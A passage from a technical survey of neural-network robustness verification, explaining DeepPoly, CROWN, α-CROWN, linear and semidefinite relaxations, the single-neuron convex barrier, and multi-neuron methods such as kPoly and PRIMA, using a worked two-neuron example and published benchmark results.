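DeepPoly's smaller triangles do not always lead to better final bounds. In the example, the true minimum of a₁ + a₂ − x₁ is 0. With λ = 0, back-substitution gives the lower bound −x₁, which can be as low as −1. With λ = 1, it gives 2x₁ − x₁ = x₁, which can also be as low as −1. With λ = ½, the slope that DeepZ uses, it gives x₁ − x₁ = 0, the true minimum. The best lower slope therefore depends on the property being verified, and later verifiers optimise it.

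### CROWN

A second group arrived at the same method without using abstract interpretation. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, started from the optimisation problem of finding the smallest perturbation that changes a network's prediction, and looked for a lower bound on its size. Their framework, CROWN, bounds every activation function above and below by a line. It then uses back-substitution, though not under that name, to eliminate the activations from the last layer to the first, choosing the upper or lower line by the sign of the coefficient. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), which checks the soundness of such rules by machine, lists DeepPoly and CROWN as a single certifier.

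CROWN's formulation also makes the last step explicit. After the elimination, the margin has a lower bound of the form w·x + d, a linear function of the input. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x⁰, its minimum is

w·x⁰ + d − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

In the example, the linear function is 0.5 − x₁. Its value at the centre is 0.5 and the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 1, so the bound is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. For a Euclidean ball, the only change to that last step is that the formula uses the length of the vector w instead of the sum. The original version of DeepPoly takes a box as its input region.

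The earlier method Fast-Lin used parallel lines above and below each ReLU, and Zhang and colleagues show that it is a special case of CROWN. Allowing the slopes to differ raised the radius they could certify by up to 26%. According to Singh and colleagues, Fast-Lin and DeepZ have exactly the same precision on fully connected ReLU networks. In the small example, back-substitution with both slopes equal to ½ also gives the same interval as the zonotope, [−1, 3]. In this setting, zonotopes amount to linear bounds whose lower slope equals the upper slope.

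### What the extra precision buys, and what it costs

We can also compare the domains by how large a ball each can verify. If the example's inputs range over [−r, r], the true maximum of a₁ + a₂ is 2r. Boxes give an upper bound of 4r, and zonotopes and linear bounds both give 3r. The margin stays positive as long as the bound is below 2.5.

| Analysis | Range of a₁ + a₂ at radius 1 | Lower bound on the margin at radius 1 | Proves robustness for radii below |
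|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | [0, 4] | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Zonotopes | [−1, 3] | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| Linear bounds | [0, 3] | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| Exact | [0, 2] | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The relational domains close a third of the gap between the box result and the exact one. The rest of the error comes from enclosing each ReLU separately, because the two upper lines allow pairs of values that the neurons cannot take together.

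In a network with L layers of n neurons each, a box analysis does work proportional to n² per layer, like an ordinary run of the network. A zonotope with k error terms needs about k times as much, because it multiplies the weight matrix by a matrix with k columns. It starts with one error term per input coordinate, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, and gains another for each unstable ReLU. Back-substitution takes up to about n²L operations for a single neuron, and so n³L² for the whole network. Zonotopes reach the same order of growth if every ReLU is unstable, but they need less work when most are stable.

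Running times depend heavily on the network and the implementation. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that DeepPoly took 8.08 times as long as DeepZ and 9.54 times as long as boxes on one MNIST network, over 750,000 queries. But in the original DeepPoly experiments, DeepPoly was up to seven times faster than DeepZ on fully connected networks and several times slower on large convolutional ones. Most coefficients in the convolutional networks are zero, which DeepZ's zonotopes exploited better.

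### The first experiments

DeepZ handled larger networks than AI2. Singh and colleagues report 97% verification accuracy on a network with 88,500 hidden units at ε = 0.1, with an average running time of 133 seconds. That accuracy reflects the network as much as the verifier. The DeepPoly experiments include the same result and show that the network was trained with DiffAI, which uses zonotope bounds in its loss and so produces networks that are unusually easy to verify.

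Singh and colleagues evaluated DeepPoly on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, keeping only those that each network classified correctly. DeepPoly clearly outperformed DeepZ on networks with ordinary training. On an MNIST network with nine layers and 1,810 hidden units, it proved 69% of the images robust at ε = 0.01, compared with 46% for DeepZ. On a network of 4,106 units, the figures were 79% and 58%.

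Part of this advantage compounds from layer to layer, because tighter intervals leave fewer unstable ReLUs to approximate in later layers. The largest gap appeared on a network with tanh activations, where DeepPoly proved robustness in 94% of cases at ε = 0.015 and DeepZ in 1%.

On the convolutional networks trained with DiffAI, the two were much closer:

| Network | Radius | DeepZ | DeepPoly | Average time, DeepZ and DeepPoly |
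|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 34,688 units | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s and 61 s |
| MNIST, 34,688 units | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s and 88 s |
| MNIST, 88,500 units | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s and 400 s |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 units | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s and 331 s |

Singh and colleagues describe DeepPoly as always more precise than its competitors on their benchmarks, but the first row is a small counterexample. This is expected because the two methods choose different lower slopes.

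They also proved robustness to rotation, which is harder to describe than a change of brightness. Rotation moves each pixel along a curve, and the program computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours. They tested a single MNIST image of the digit 3, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.001 and then the whole image to rotate by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees.

One box around all the resulting images was far too large for a proof. Singh and colleagues divided the range into 220 slices of half a degree, and each slice into 300 smaller pieces. They bounded the pixels for every piece with interval arithmetic, put one box around each slice's 300 results, and ran DeepPoly on each of the 220 boxes. The proof took about eight minutes. It failed when they used the 220 slices without dividing them further. This was the first proof of robustness to rotations of this kind, although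 it covers only one image and a network of 610 hidden units. Branch and bound also cuts hard regions into easier ones, but more systematically.

### Millions of neurons

Back-substitution parallelises well because the bounds of neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other. It therefore suits graphics processors (GPUs), and several groups wrote GPU versions. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) compared their system, Scepter, with baseline implementations. The largest network that any baseline completed was ResNet34, with about 968,000 neurons. Scepter completes DeepPoly on ResNet50, an image classifier with 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16, which has 13.6 million.

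Scepter gains its speed by working out only once per architecture which coefficients in back-substitution can be non-zero. Back-substitution multiplies large tables of coefficients that are mostly zeros, and the architecture alone determines where the non-zero entries can be. For example, if a convolution in which each output reads three neighbouring inputs is followed by a ReLU and another such convolution, the final bound on each output involves a window of at most five inputs, whatever the weights are. Ordinary implementations work out these patterns again during every analysis, in between the numerical operations, and the GPU often has to wait for the result. Scepter instead generates a program for each architecture that contains little besides the arithmetic and can run with any weights and any input region.

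The patterns also determine how much memory the analysis needs. A convolution applies the same few weights at every position, so its coefficients take little memory. Once the analysis multiplies those weights by ReLU slopes, which differ from neuron to neuron, each position needs its own coefficients. For a layer with 32 by 32 positions, this increases the storage by a factor of 1,024.

On GPUs, Scepter ran DeepPoly on average 5.69 times faster than auto_LiRPA, a widely used library for linear bounds, and 6.57 times faster than GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly. On CPUs, it was 87 times faster than the older ERAN implementation of DeepPoly and 522 times faster than ERAN's DeepZ.

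An analysis can finish and still return bounds too loose to prove anything. Singh and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, Scepter computes the same bounds as the general program, so it also fails to prove any property that DeepPoly fails to prove in one pass. Speed helps precision indirectly when a verifier splits the input region into many parts and analyses each one. On a benchmark of 80 such problems, Scepter solved all 80 within 19 seconds each, while the same splitting procedure with auto_LiRPA solved 12 within 25 seconds. On a second benchmark of 36 problems, Scepter solved 33 and auto_LiRPA solved 32.

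### Attention layers

The methods so far rely on affine layers being easy to handle. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also combine neurons in attention layers. An attention layer computes a score for each pair of tokens (words or pieces of words) by multiplying numbers derived from one token by numbers derived from the other. The softmax function turns those scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses the weights to average other numbers derived from the tokens. The scores and the average both involve multiplying numbers that depend on the input by each other, so the exact rule for affine layers does not apply.

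Shared error terms are still useful when two variables are multiplied. If q = 2 + e₁ and k = 2 − e₁, interval arithmetic puts both factors in [1, 3] and their product in [1, 9]. Multiplying the affine forms cancels the linear terms and gives 4 − e₁², whose true range is [3, 4]. A zonotope can't represent e₁², but replacing −e₁² with −½ + ½e₂, where e₂ is a new error term, keeps the range exact in this case. In general, multiplying affine forms with many error terms leaves a large remainder, and each replacement discards information about how the product depends on the inputs.

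*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) adapts zonotopes to these layers in a verifier called DeepT. Its multi-norm zonotopes can limit the combined size of a group of error terms as well as the size of each one, so they can exactly represent a round ball of inputs that an ordinary zonotope could only enclose. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed linear bounds with families of bounds with adjustable parameters, much like the adjustable slope of a ReLU's lower bound. This method verifies many cases that earlier methods could not, and its advantage grows with the depth of the network.

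Polynomial zonotopes instead keep products such as e₁² as they are. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives a sound softmax rule for them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related domain to transformers ranging from a synthetic one with 1,218 parameters and four tokens to BERT-tiny and GPT-2. For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, it checks next-token predictions. These checks are not strict proofs, because the method estimates part of its approximation error from samples, which can miss the worst case.

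The properties are also weaker than they may sound. Perturbations for transformers usually stay within a small ball around each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Most points in the ball correspond to no token, and a synonym's embedding may lie well outside it.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews a different route to certification, in which designers build networks whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Standard attention has no such global limit because it multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, although its outputs stay bounded on any bounded set of inputs. According to the review, no transformer is known to have been certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

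## Robustness verification as a convex optimisation problem

Boxes, zonotopes and linear bounds all fail to prove that the two-neuron example is robust at radius 1, although it is. Each method encloses the ReLU in a different shape, and we don't yet know whether a better shape would have succeeded. Convex optimisation lets us find out by writing the smallest margin as the optimal value of a minimisation problem and relaxing the constraints that make the problem hard. The relaxed problem shows how good a bound a whole family of methods can reach.

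Let a be the output of the last hidden layer. The margin over a rival class is then c·a + d, where c and d are the differences between the two classes' weights and biases. The smallest margin in the ball is the minimum of c·a + d over all inputs and neuron values that satisfy three sets of constraints:

- |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε for every input coordinate i;
- z = Wa′ + b for every hidden layer, where a′ is the output of the layer before it (the input x for the first layer);
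- a = ReLU(z) for every hidden neuron.

The first two sets are linear, and so is the ReLU constraint of a stable neuron. Each unstable neuron adds one non-convex constraint, and only these constraints make the problem hard.

### The triangle relaxation

Suppose that some earlier analysis has put z in [l, u], with l < 0 < u. Over this interval, the graph of the ReLU consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). Any convex set that contains the graph must contain these three corners, and so the whole triangle between them. The triangle is therefore the convex hull of the graph, the smallest convex set that contains it. Three inequalities describe it:

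a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

DeepPoly keeps the triangle's upper line but only one of its two lower lines. The triangle has half the area of DeepZ's parallelogram.

Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation turns the problem into a linear programme. Every real run of the network satisfies the programme's constraints, so the programme's minimum cannot be higher than the true minimum margin, and a positive minimum proves robustness. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, note that Ehlers had already used this relaxation as one step of an exact solver.

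In the example, both ReLUs have the interval [−2, 2], so their upper lines are a₁ ≤ ½z₁ + 1 and a₂ ≤ ½z₂ + 1. At the input (1, 0), z₁ = z₂ = 1, and the triangles allow a₁ = a₂ = 1.5, whereas the real network gives a₁ = a₂ = 1. The programme's maximum for a₁ + a₂ is therefore at least 3. Back-substitution has already shown that the upper lines allow no more than 3, so the maximum is exactly 3 and the lower bound on the margin is still −0.5. Keeping the second lower line does not help here because an upper bound on a₁ + a₂ uses only the upper lines.

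### Any dual point gives a sound bound

The programme has at least one variable per neuron, and a verifier has to solve it once for every rival class and every image. Wong and Kolter considered this impractical for deep networks and used the programme's dual instead.

The dual of a linear programme is the problem of choosing non-negative multipliers for the inequalities so that their weighted sum gives the tightest bound on the objective. For a₁ + a₂, adding the two upper lines and the inequality x₁ ≤ 1, each with multiplier 1, gives the same bound of 3 as back-substitution. These three multipliers are therefore a feasible point of the dual. No other multipliers can prove a smaller upper bound, because the objective reaches 3 at the input (1, 0) with a₁ = a₂ = 1.5. Whenever a linear programme has a finite optimum, the best multipliers give a bound equal to that optimum.

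Badly chosen multipliers still give a valid lower bound on the margin, though a weaker one, so a verifier can use any feasible dual point. If a solver stops early on the original, or primal, programme, it returns a value above the programme's minimum and possibly above the true minimum margin, so that value cannot certify robustness.

Wong and Kolter showed that a dual point takes only one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network:

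1. Start with the coefficients c of the margin on the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. At each ReLU, set the coefficient to 0 if the neuron is inactive and leave it alone if the neuron is active. If the neuron is unstable, multiply a negative coefficient by u/(u − l) and a positive one by some λ between 0 and 1.
3. At each affine layer, multiply the list of coefficients by the transposed weight matrix.
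4. At the input, take the minimum over the ball as CROWN does, and add the constants collected on the way from biases and upper lines.

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, follows the same steps, except that every ReLU multiplies its coefficient by 0 or 1.

The number λ is the share of the dual weight on the triangle's lower side a ≥ z, and 1 − λ is the share on the other lower side, a ≥ 0. Combining the two inequalities in these proportions gives a ≥ λz, which is the lower line of DeepPoly and CROWN with slope λ. The backward pass is the same as their back-substitution. Wong and Kolter chose λ = u/(u − l) for every unstable neuron, the slope that DeepZ and Fast-Lin use. Positive and negative coefficients then get the same multiplier, which makes the whole pass linear.

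*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman et al., 2019) works out this correspondence for the whole family of methods. In the primal view, back-substitution greedily solves a looser programme in which each neuron keeps only one lower and one upper line. In the dual view, the same calculation evaluates one feasible point without searching for the best one. An abstract interpreter and an optimiser that use the same slopes therefore compute the same bound, and the triangle programme built on the same intervals is always at least as tight.

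The triangle relaxation requires an interval for every hidden neuron. Wong and Kolter compute these intervals one layer at a time with the same dual calculation, taking each neuron in turn as the objective. On a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons, the true range of one output at a small radius was [1.81, 1.85]. Passing boxes from layer to layer gave [−11.68, 13.47], whereas their relaxation closely followed the true set of outputs. At five times that radius, their relaxation was also much looser, because many more neurons were unstable.

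### α-CROWN: improving the slopes by gradient steps

Since every λ between 0 and 1 is sound, a verifier can treat the lower slopes as variables and search for good ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Fast and Complete* (2020), with a method now known as α-CROWN after their letter for the slopes. It computes a bound with initial slopes, differentiates the bound with respect to each slope, adjusts the slopes slightly in the direction that tightens the bound, and returns any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint. The verifier can stop after any step because the bound is always valid.

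Suppose that the rival class in the example had the score a₁ − a₂ instead of a₁ + a₂. Its true maximum is 2, at the corner (1, 1). An upper bound needs the upper line for a₁ and a lower line a₂ ≥ λz₂ for a₂:

a₁ − a₂ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 − λ(x₁ − x₂) = 1 + (½ − λ)x₁ + (½ + λ)x₂.

Over the ball, the right-hand side is at most 1 + |½ − λ| + ½ + λ. For λ between 0 and ½ this equals 2, the true maximum. For larger λ it equals 1 + 2λ, which reaches 3 at λ = 1. Gradient descent with step size 0.1 lowers the slope λ from 1 to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.4, which lowers the bound from 3 to 2.6, 2.2 and then 2. If the correct class's score is 2.5, the initial bound of 3 is too loose to prove robustness, but the final bound of 2 proves it.

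DeepPoly is the special case with no gradient steps and every slope set to 0 or 1, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) points out. Each gradient step requires another full backward pass. On a GPU this is still one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear programme, according to Xu and colleagues.

If the neurons' intervals are fixed, the best slopes give exactly the optimum of the triangle programme, but gradient steps may not find them, so α-CROWN can be slightly looser than a linear programming solver. It can also be tighter, as Xu and colleagues found, because the slopes affect the intervals of later neurons, and tighter intervals mean smaller triangles. A linear programme has to take the intervals as given, since making them variables would make the problem non-linear.

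A third neuron in the example shows the difference. Let z₃ = a₁ − a₂ − 2.5 and a₃ = ReLU(z₃). Since a₁ − a₂ never exceeds 2, this neuron is always inactive. With slope 0 for the first ReLU and slope 1 for the second, back-substitution gives the interval [−4.5, 0.5] for z₃, so the neuron looks unstable. A linear programme built on that interval bounds z₃ above by −0.5, but the triangle's upper line, a₃ ≤ 0.1(z₃ + 4.5), still lets a₃ reach 0.4. If α-CROWN first lowers the second slope to 0.4, the interval's upper end drops to −0.5 and a₃ becomes 0.

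Xu and colleagues observed the same effect on a real network. α-CROWN's bounds quickly became tighter than those from a linear programme built on unoptimised intervals, and a new programme built on the improved intervals was only slightly tighter than α-CROWN. α-CROWN is now the first stage of the branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes.

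The upper bound on the original score a₁ + a₂ contains no lower slope, so α-CROWN leaves it at 3.

### The single-neuron barrier

Salman and colleagues studied the limits of all verifiers that replace each activation function, over an interval, with a convex function below it and a concave function above it. These include boxes, DeepZ, DeepPoly, CROWN and the dual method of Wong and Kolter. For ReLUs, the tightest such pair of functions is the triangle, and none of these verifiers can prove tighter bounds than the triangle programme does when its intervals are the tightest that triangle programmes can provide. The same limit applies to α-CROWN, which came later.

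They also proved that a seemingly stronger approach has the same limit. The Lagrangian dual of the exact problem keeps the ReLUs exact but allows neuron values to violate the network's equations, adding a penalty for each violation. The penalties are chosen to give the highest lower bound. For fixed penalties, the minimisation splits into one small problem per neuron, which minimises a linear function over the graph of a single ReLU. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, and the convex hull of the ReLU's graph is the triangle, so this dual gives the same bound as the triangle programme.

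To find out how high the limit is in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the tightest triangle programme exactly. This takes two linear programmes per hidden neuron to find its interval, then one per rival class. Their experiments ran on 1,000 CPU nodes and used more than 22 CPU-years. For comparison, they also ran Wong and Kolter's greedy dual method and an exact solver, which gives each unstable ReLU a 0-1 variable and had a one-hour time limit. The table shows certified accuracy on MNIST for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last column gives the highest value still possible, given the counterexamples the exact solver found.

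| Training | Radius | Greedy dual | Tightest triangle programme | Exact solver | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 83.8% |
| Wong and Kolter's certified training | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Wong and Kolter's certified training | 0.3 | 33.2% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 40.2% |

On the adversarially trained network, the extra computation raised certified accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The exact solver proved another 27% of the images robust, so the gap is due to the looseness of the triangle relaxation rather than to weak attacks.

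A second experiment measured the largest radius each method could certify on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the radius at which PGD found an adversarial example was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times. Some of this gap may be due to PGD missing adversarial examples at smaller radii.

The theorem proves that a ceiling exists, but not that it is low on every network. On the networks with certified training, the triangle programme came within three points of the exact answer, so training can fit a network to its verifier. Salman and colleagues make this point and add that interval bounds, though usually very loose, had already produced some of the best certified accuracies when used in training.

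The ceiling also applies only to a particular way of relaxing the problem. Although people often call it the single-neuron barrier, what matters is that the triangle describes a neuron's output as a function of its own input z and nothing else. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one neuron at a time, but relaxes the ReLU together with the affine function that feeds it. In the example, this allows the inequality

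a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂,

which holds because x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 + x₂ and 1 + x₂ is never negative. Similarly, a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2, the exact maximum, and the network is proved robust. The triangle can't express either inequality, since it depends on z₁ = x₁ + x₂ but not on how the two inputs contribute to that sum. On benchmark networks, a fast propagation algorithm based on such inequalities beat the strongest algorithm that the barrier allows. Other methods get past it by relaxing several neurons together or by splitting unstable neurons into cases.

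### Semidefinite relaxations

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, took a different route around the triangle. They noticed that three conditions describe a ReLU exactly:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0.

The last constraint requires a to equal either 0 or z, and the first two then make it the larger of these. An input range of [−1, 1] likewise becomes x² ≤ 1. The whole problem now consists of linear and quadratic constraints.

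Next, let P be the matrix of all pairwise products of entries in a list containing the number 1 and all the network's variables. Every constraint is linear in the entries of P. The only remaining non-convex requirement is that these entries be products of single numbers. The relaxation requires only that P be positive semidefinite, which means that its entries are the pairwise dot products of some list of vectors. Positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, and minimising a linear function over them under linear constraints is called semidefinite programming.

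In effect, the relaxation replaces every number with a vector and every product with a dot product. A fixed unit vector e stands for the number 1, and a variable's value is its vector's component along e. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the same two neurons as in the running example, and there one can work out the bound by hand:

- The constraints x₁² ≤ 1 and x₂² ≤ 1 say that the vectors for x₁ and x₂ have length at most 1.
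- The condition a(a − z) = 0 says that the vector a is perpendicular to a − z. It therefore lies on the sphere that has the vector z as a diameter. The largest value a can take on that sphere is half the value of z plus half the length of z.
- Adding this up for both neurons, a₁ + a₂ is at most the value of x₁ plus half the combined length of the vectors z₁ and z₂. The value of x₁ is at most 1.
- Since z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, their squared lengths add up to twice the squared lengths of x₁ and x₂, which is at most 4. Their combined length is then at most 2√2.

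The bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, so the margin is at least 0.08 and the network is proved robust. The triangles' upper lines, ½z + 1, correspond to giving z₁ and z₂ length 2 at the same time. Positive semidefiniteness rules this out because both vectors come from the same two inputs.

For a single ReLU, the triangle is the convex hull, so no convex relaxation can be tighter, and the semidefinite one is sometimes looser. If the input z lies in [−1, 3], then at z = 0 the triangle allows an output a of up to 0.75 and the semidefinite relaxation allows up to 0.87. The semidefinite relaxation's advantage appears when many neurons share inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for one hidden layer of m neurons with d inputs and random weights of ±1, the triangle bound on the sum of the outputs is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times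 (m√d + d√m). When m = d, the ratio of the triangle bound to the semidefinite bound grows like √d.

They compared the relaxations on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.1. On a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, trained with a different certificate, triangles certified 3% of the images and the semidefinite relaxation 80%. On a similar network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, the figures were 78% and 80%. On an adversarially trained network with three hidden layers, triangles certified none of the images and the semidefinite relaxation certified 82%, while an attack succeeded on 9%. The last comparison exaggerates the weakness of triangles, because both relaxations used intervals from a box analysis, which are loose beyond the first layer. The results for one hidden layer do not have this problem.

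The semidefinite programme took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 for the linear one. Its matrix has an entry for every pair of variables, and the running time of standard solvers grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) reduced memory use to an amount proportional to the number of neurons by applying a gradient-type method to the dual, with steps that are forward and backward passes through the network. On two networks not specially trained for verification, certified accuracy rose from 1% to 88% on MNIST and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10. *(DNN)^2* (2026) added the stricter condition that the matrix has no negative entries, and used a compact factorised form to reduce the computing resources needed.

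### SDP-CROWN

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds part of the semidefinite bound to linear bound propagation. It is designed for perturbations of limited Euclidean length, where the possible inputs form a ball of radius ρ. Ordinary bound propagation computes its linear bounds over the box around that ball. In n dimensions, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so the bounds also cover inputs that an attacker cannot use.

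SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes from bound propagation and tightens the constant term of each linear bound, using a formula derived from the dual of a small semidefinite programme. The formula has one extra parameter per layer, and any non-negative value of it gives a sound bound, so gradient steps can tune it along with the slopes. For example, on the disc of radius 1, bound propagation gives ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) the upper bound ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1. SDP-CROWN lowers the constant from 1 to 1/√2, or about 0.71. No smaller constant would be sound, because the new bound touches the function at x₁ = x₂ = 1/√2. For one layer of n ReLUs and a ball centred at zero, Chiu and colleagues prove that the constant can improve by a factor of up to √n. Their evidence for deeper networks is only experimental.

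The experiments used 200 images per network. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and a Euclidean radius of 8/255, α-CROWN certified 2.5% of images and took 47 seconds per image. Three verifiers that add case splits or further constraints certified at most 6% and took nearly five minutes per image. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% at 73 seconds per image, and an attack showed that no method could certify more than 72.5%.

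This success depends partly on the networks, all of which Chiu and colleagues retrained so that their outputs change slowly with their inputs. Without this retraining, no method would have certified much. A crude bound that multiplies how much each layer can stretch its input certified 47.5% on the same network in about a second, far more than α-CROWN. SDP-CROWN is also looser than a full semidefinite relaxation. On a small MNIST network, SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% of images in 2.5 seconds each, while the full relaxation certified 53%, close to the 54% limit set by the attack, but took about 18 minutes per image. The full relaxation was too slow to run on any of the other networks.

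## Relaxing several neurons together

Semidefinite relaxations prove the two-neuron example robust because they account for the inputs that the neurons share, but they are slow. Linear inequalities can also prove it robust if each one may involve several neurons.

A ReLU's output is the average of its input and the input's absolute value, a = ½(z + |z|). In the example, therefore,

a₁ + a₂ = ½(z₁ + z₂) + ½(|z₁| + |z₂|).

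The triangles use only |z₁| ≤ 2 and |z₂| ≤ 2, which bounds the last term by 2. But the reachable pairs fill the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, so the last term is at most 1:

a₁ + a₂ ≤ ½(z₁ + z₂) + 1.

Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, the right-hand side is x₁ + 1, which is at most 2. The lower bound on the margin is now 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which is the true minimum and proves the property.

This inequality also makes the upper lines of both triangles redundant. A ReLU always satisfies a₂ ≥ ½z₂, and subtracting that from the joint inequality leaves a₁ ≤ ½z₁ + 1.

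### kPoly: convex hulls for small groups

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, use the same diamond to introduce kPoly, a verifier that finds such inequalities automatically. It divides a layer's unstable neurons into groups of k and treats each group as follows:

1. It uses DeepPoly to bound every sum of the group's inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities. For two neurons there are eight, and in the example the bounds on z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ describe the diamond exactly.
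2. It cuts the resulting shape into 2ᵏ pieces, one for each combination of signs. Within a piece, every ReLU is linear.
3. It computes the convex hull of all the pieces in the 2k-dimensional space of the group's inputs and outputs, and adds the inequalities that describe the hull to the linear programme.

Grouping the whole layer would give the best result, but the number of pieces doubles with every neuron, and the computation needed for an exact hull grows exponentially with the dimension. kPoly computes exact hulls for groups of two or three neurons. For groups of five, it combines the hulls of all the triples in the group.

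Singh and colleagues measured the effect on a deep MNIST network by computing the volume of the box around its ten outputs. The volume fell from 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with triangles to 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with triples. Volume multiplies ten widths together, so it exaggerates the improvement in each one. Pairs made the typical output interval about five times narrower, and triples narrowed it by a further factor of 1.7.

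On the first 100 test regions for a convolutional MNIST network, kPoly verified 20 with triangle relaxations alone and 35 with joint constraints. It groups the neurons with the largest triangles together, but random groups did almost as well, verifying 34.

### PRIMA: approximate hulls, many more groups

The time needed to compute hulls limits how many groups kPoly can use. An exact hull for four ReLUs takes several minutes. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) reduced this to under 50 milliseconds with two changes.

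The first change is to add the output variables one at a time, so that most of the hulls have fewer dimensions. In the example:

- Cut the diamond at z₁ = 0 and consider the left half, where |z₂| ≤ 2 + z₁. Add the variable a₂, which equals z₂ where z₂ is positive and 0 elsewhere. The hull of these two pieces is three-dimensional, and its upper face is a₂ ≤ ½(z₁ + z₂) + 1.
- In the right half, |z₂| ≤ 2 − z₁, and the same step gives a₂ ≤ ½(z₂ − z₁) + 1.
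- Now add a₁. It is 0 on the left and z₁ on the right, so on both sides a₁ + a₂ ≤ ½(z₁ + z₂) + 1. An inequality that holds on both halves also holds on their hull.

The other change is to compute each hull only approximately. Every polytope (a bounded set with flat sides) that has the origin in its interior has a dual polytope, whose corners correspond to the original's sides. The dual of the hull of two polytopes is the intersection of their duals. The standard algorithm builds that intersection by adding one constraint at a time, and the number of corners can become very large along the way. PRIMA adds all the constraints in one step and looks for new corners only on lines between an old corner that satisfies them and one that does not. This may miss some corners, which makes the intersection too small. Duality reverses inclusion, so the hull is then too large, which is still sound. The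 method is exact in up to three dimensions and takes polynomial time.

Müller and colleagues found that this speed was better spent on more groups of neurons than on larger ones. All their experiments use groups of three, which may overlap. Approximate hulls also make joint constraints practical for curved activation functions. For three such neurons, computing an exact hull can take minutes, while PRIMA computes an approximate one in 10 milliseconds. On one MNIST network with tanh activations, DeepPoly proved 18 of 98 images robust in 0.4 seconds per image, and PRIMA proved 52 in about three minutes per image.

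They also analysed a network with 107,000 neurons that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. At a radius of 2/255, DeepPoly's bounds left an average range of 19.6 degrees for the predicted angle. PRIMA reduced this to 16.5 degrees, which is still a very wide range for steering.

### Relaxing a ReLU together with its affine layer

The inequalities a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, which proved the example robust in the previous section, belong to a family that *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* derives for any ReLU and the affine function before it. Let a = ReLU(z), where z is an affine function of inputs that range over a box. To simplify the general rule, let tᵢ be input i rescaled to equal 0 at the end of its interval where z is lowest and 1 at the end where z is highest. Let rᵢ be the amount by which z rises as tᵢ goes from 0 to 1.

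Now choose a set I of inputs and one further input h. Write ℓ(I) for the value of z when the inputs in I are at 0 and all the others are at 1. If ℓ(I) ≥ 0, but moving h to 0 as well would make z negative, then

a ≤ (the sum of rᵢtᵢ over all i in I) + ℓ(I)tₕ.

It is enough to check this at the corners of the box, because a convex function that stays below a linear one at every corner stays below it throughout the box. At a corner with tₕ = 1, the right-hand side is non-negative, and it is at least z because the inputs outside I contribute at most what they do in ℓ(I). At a corner with tₕ = 0, the right-hand side is the sum over I, which is non-negative and greater than z.

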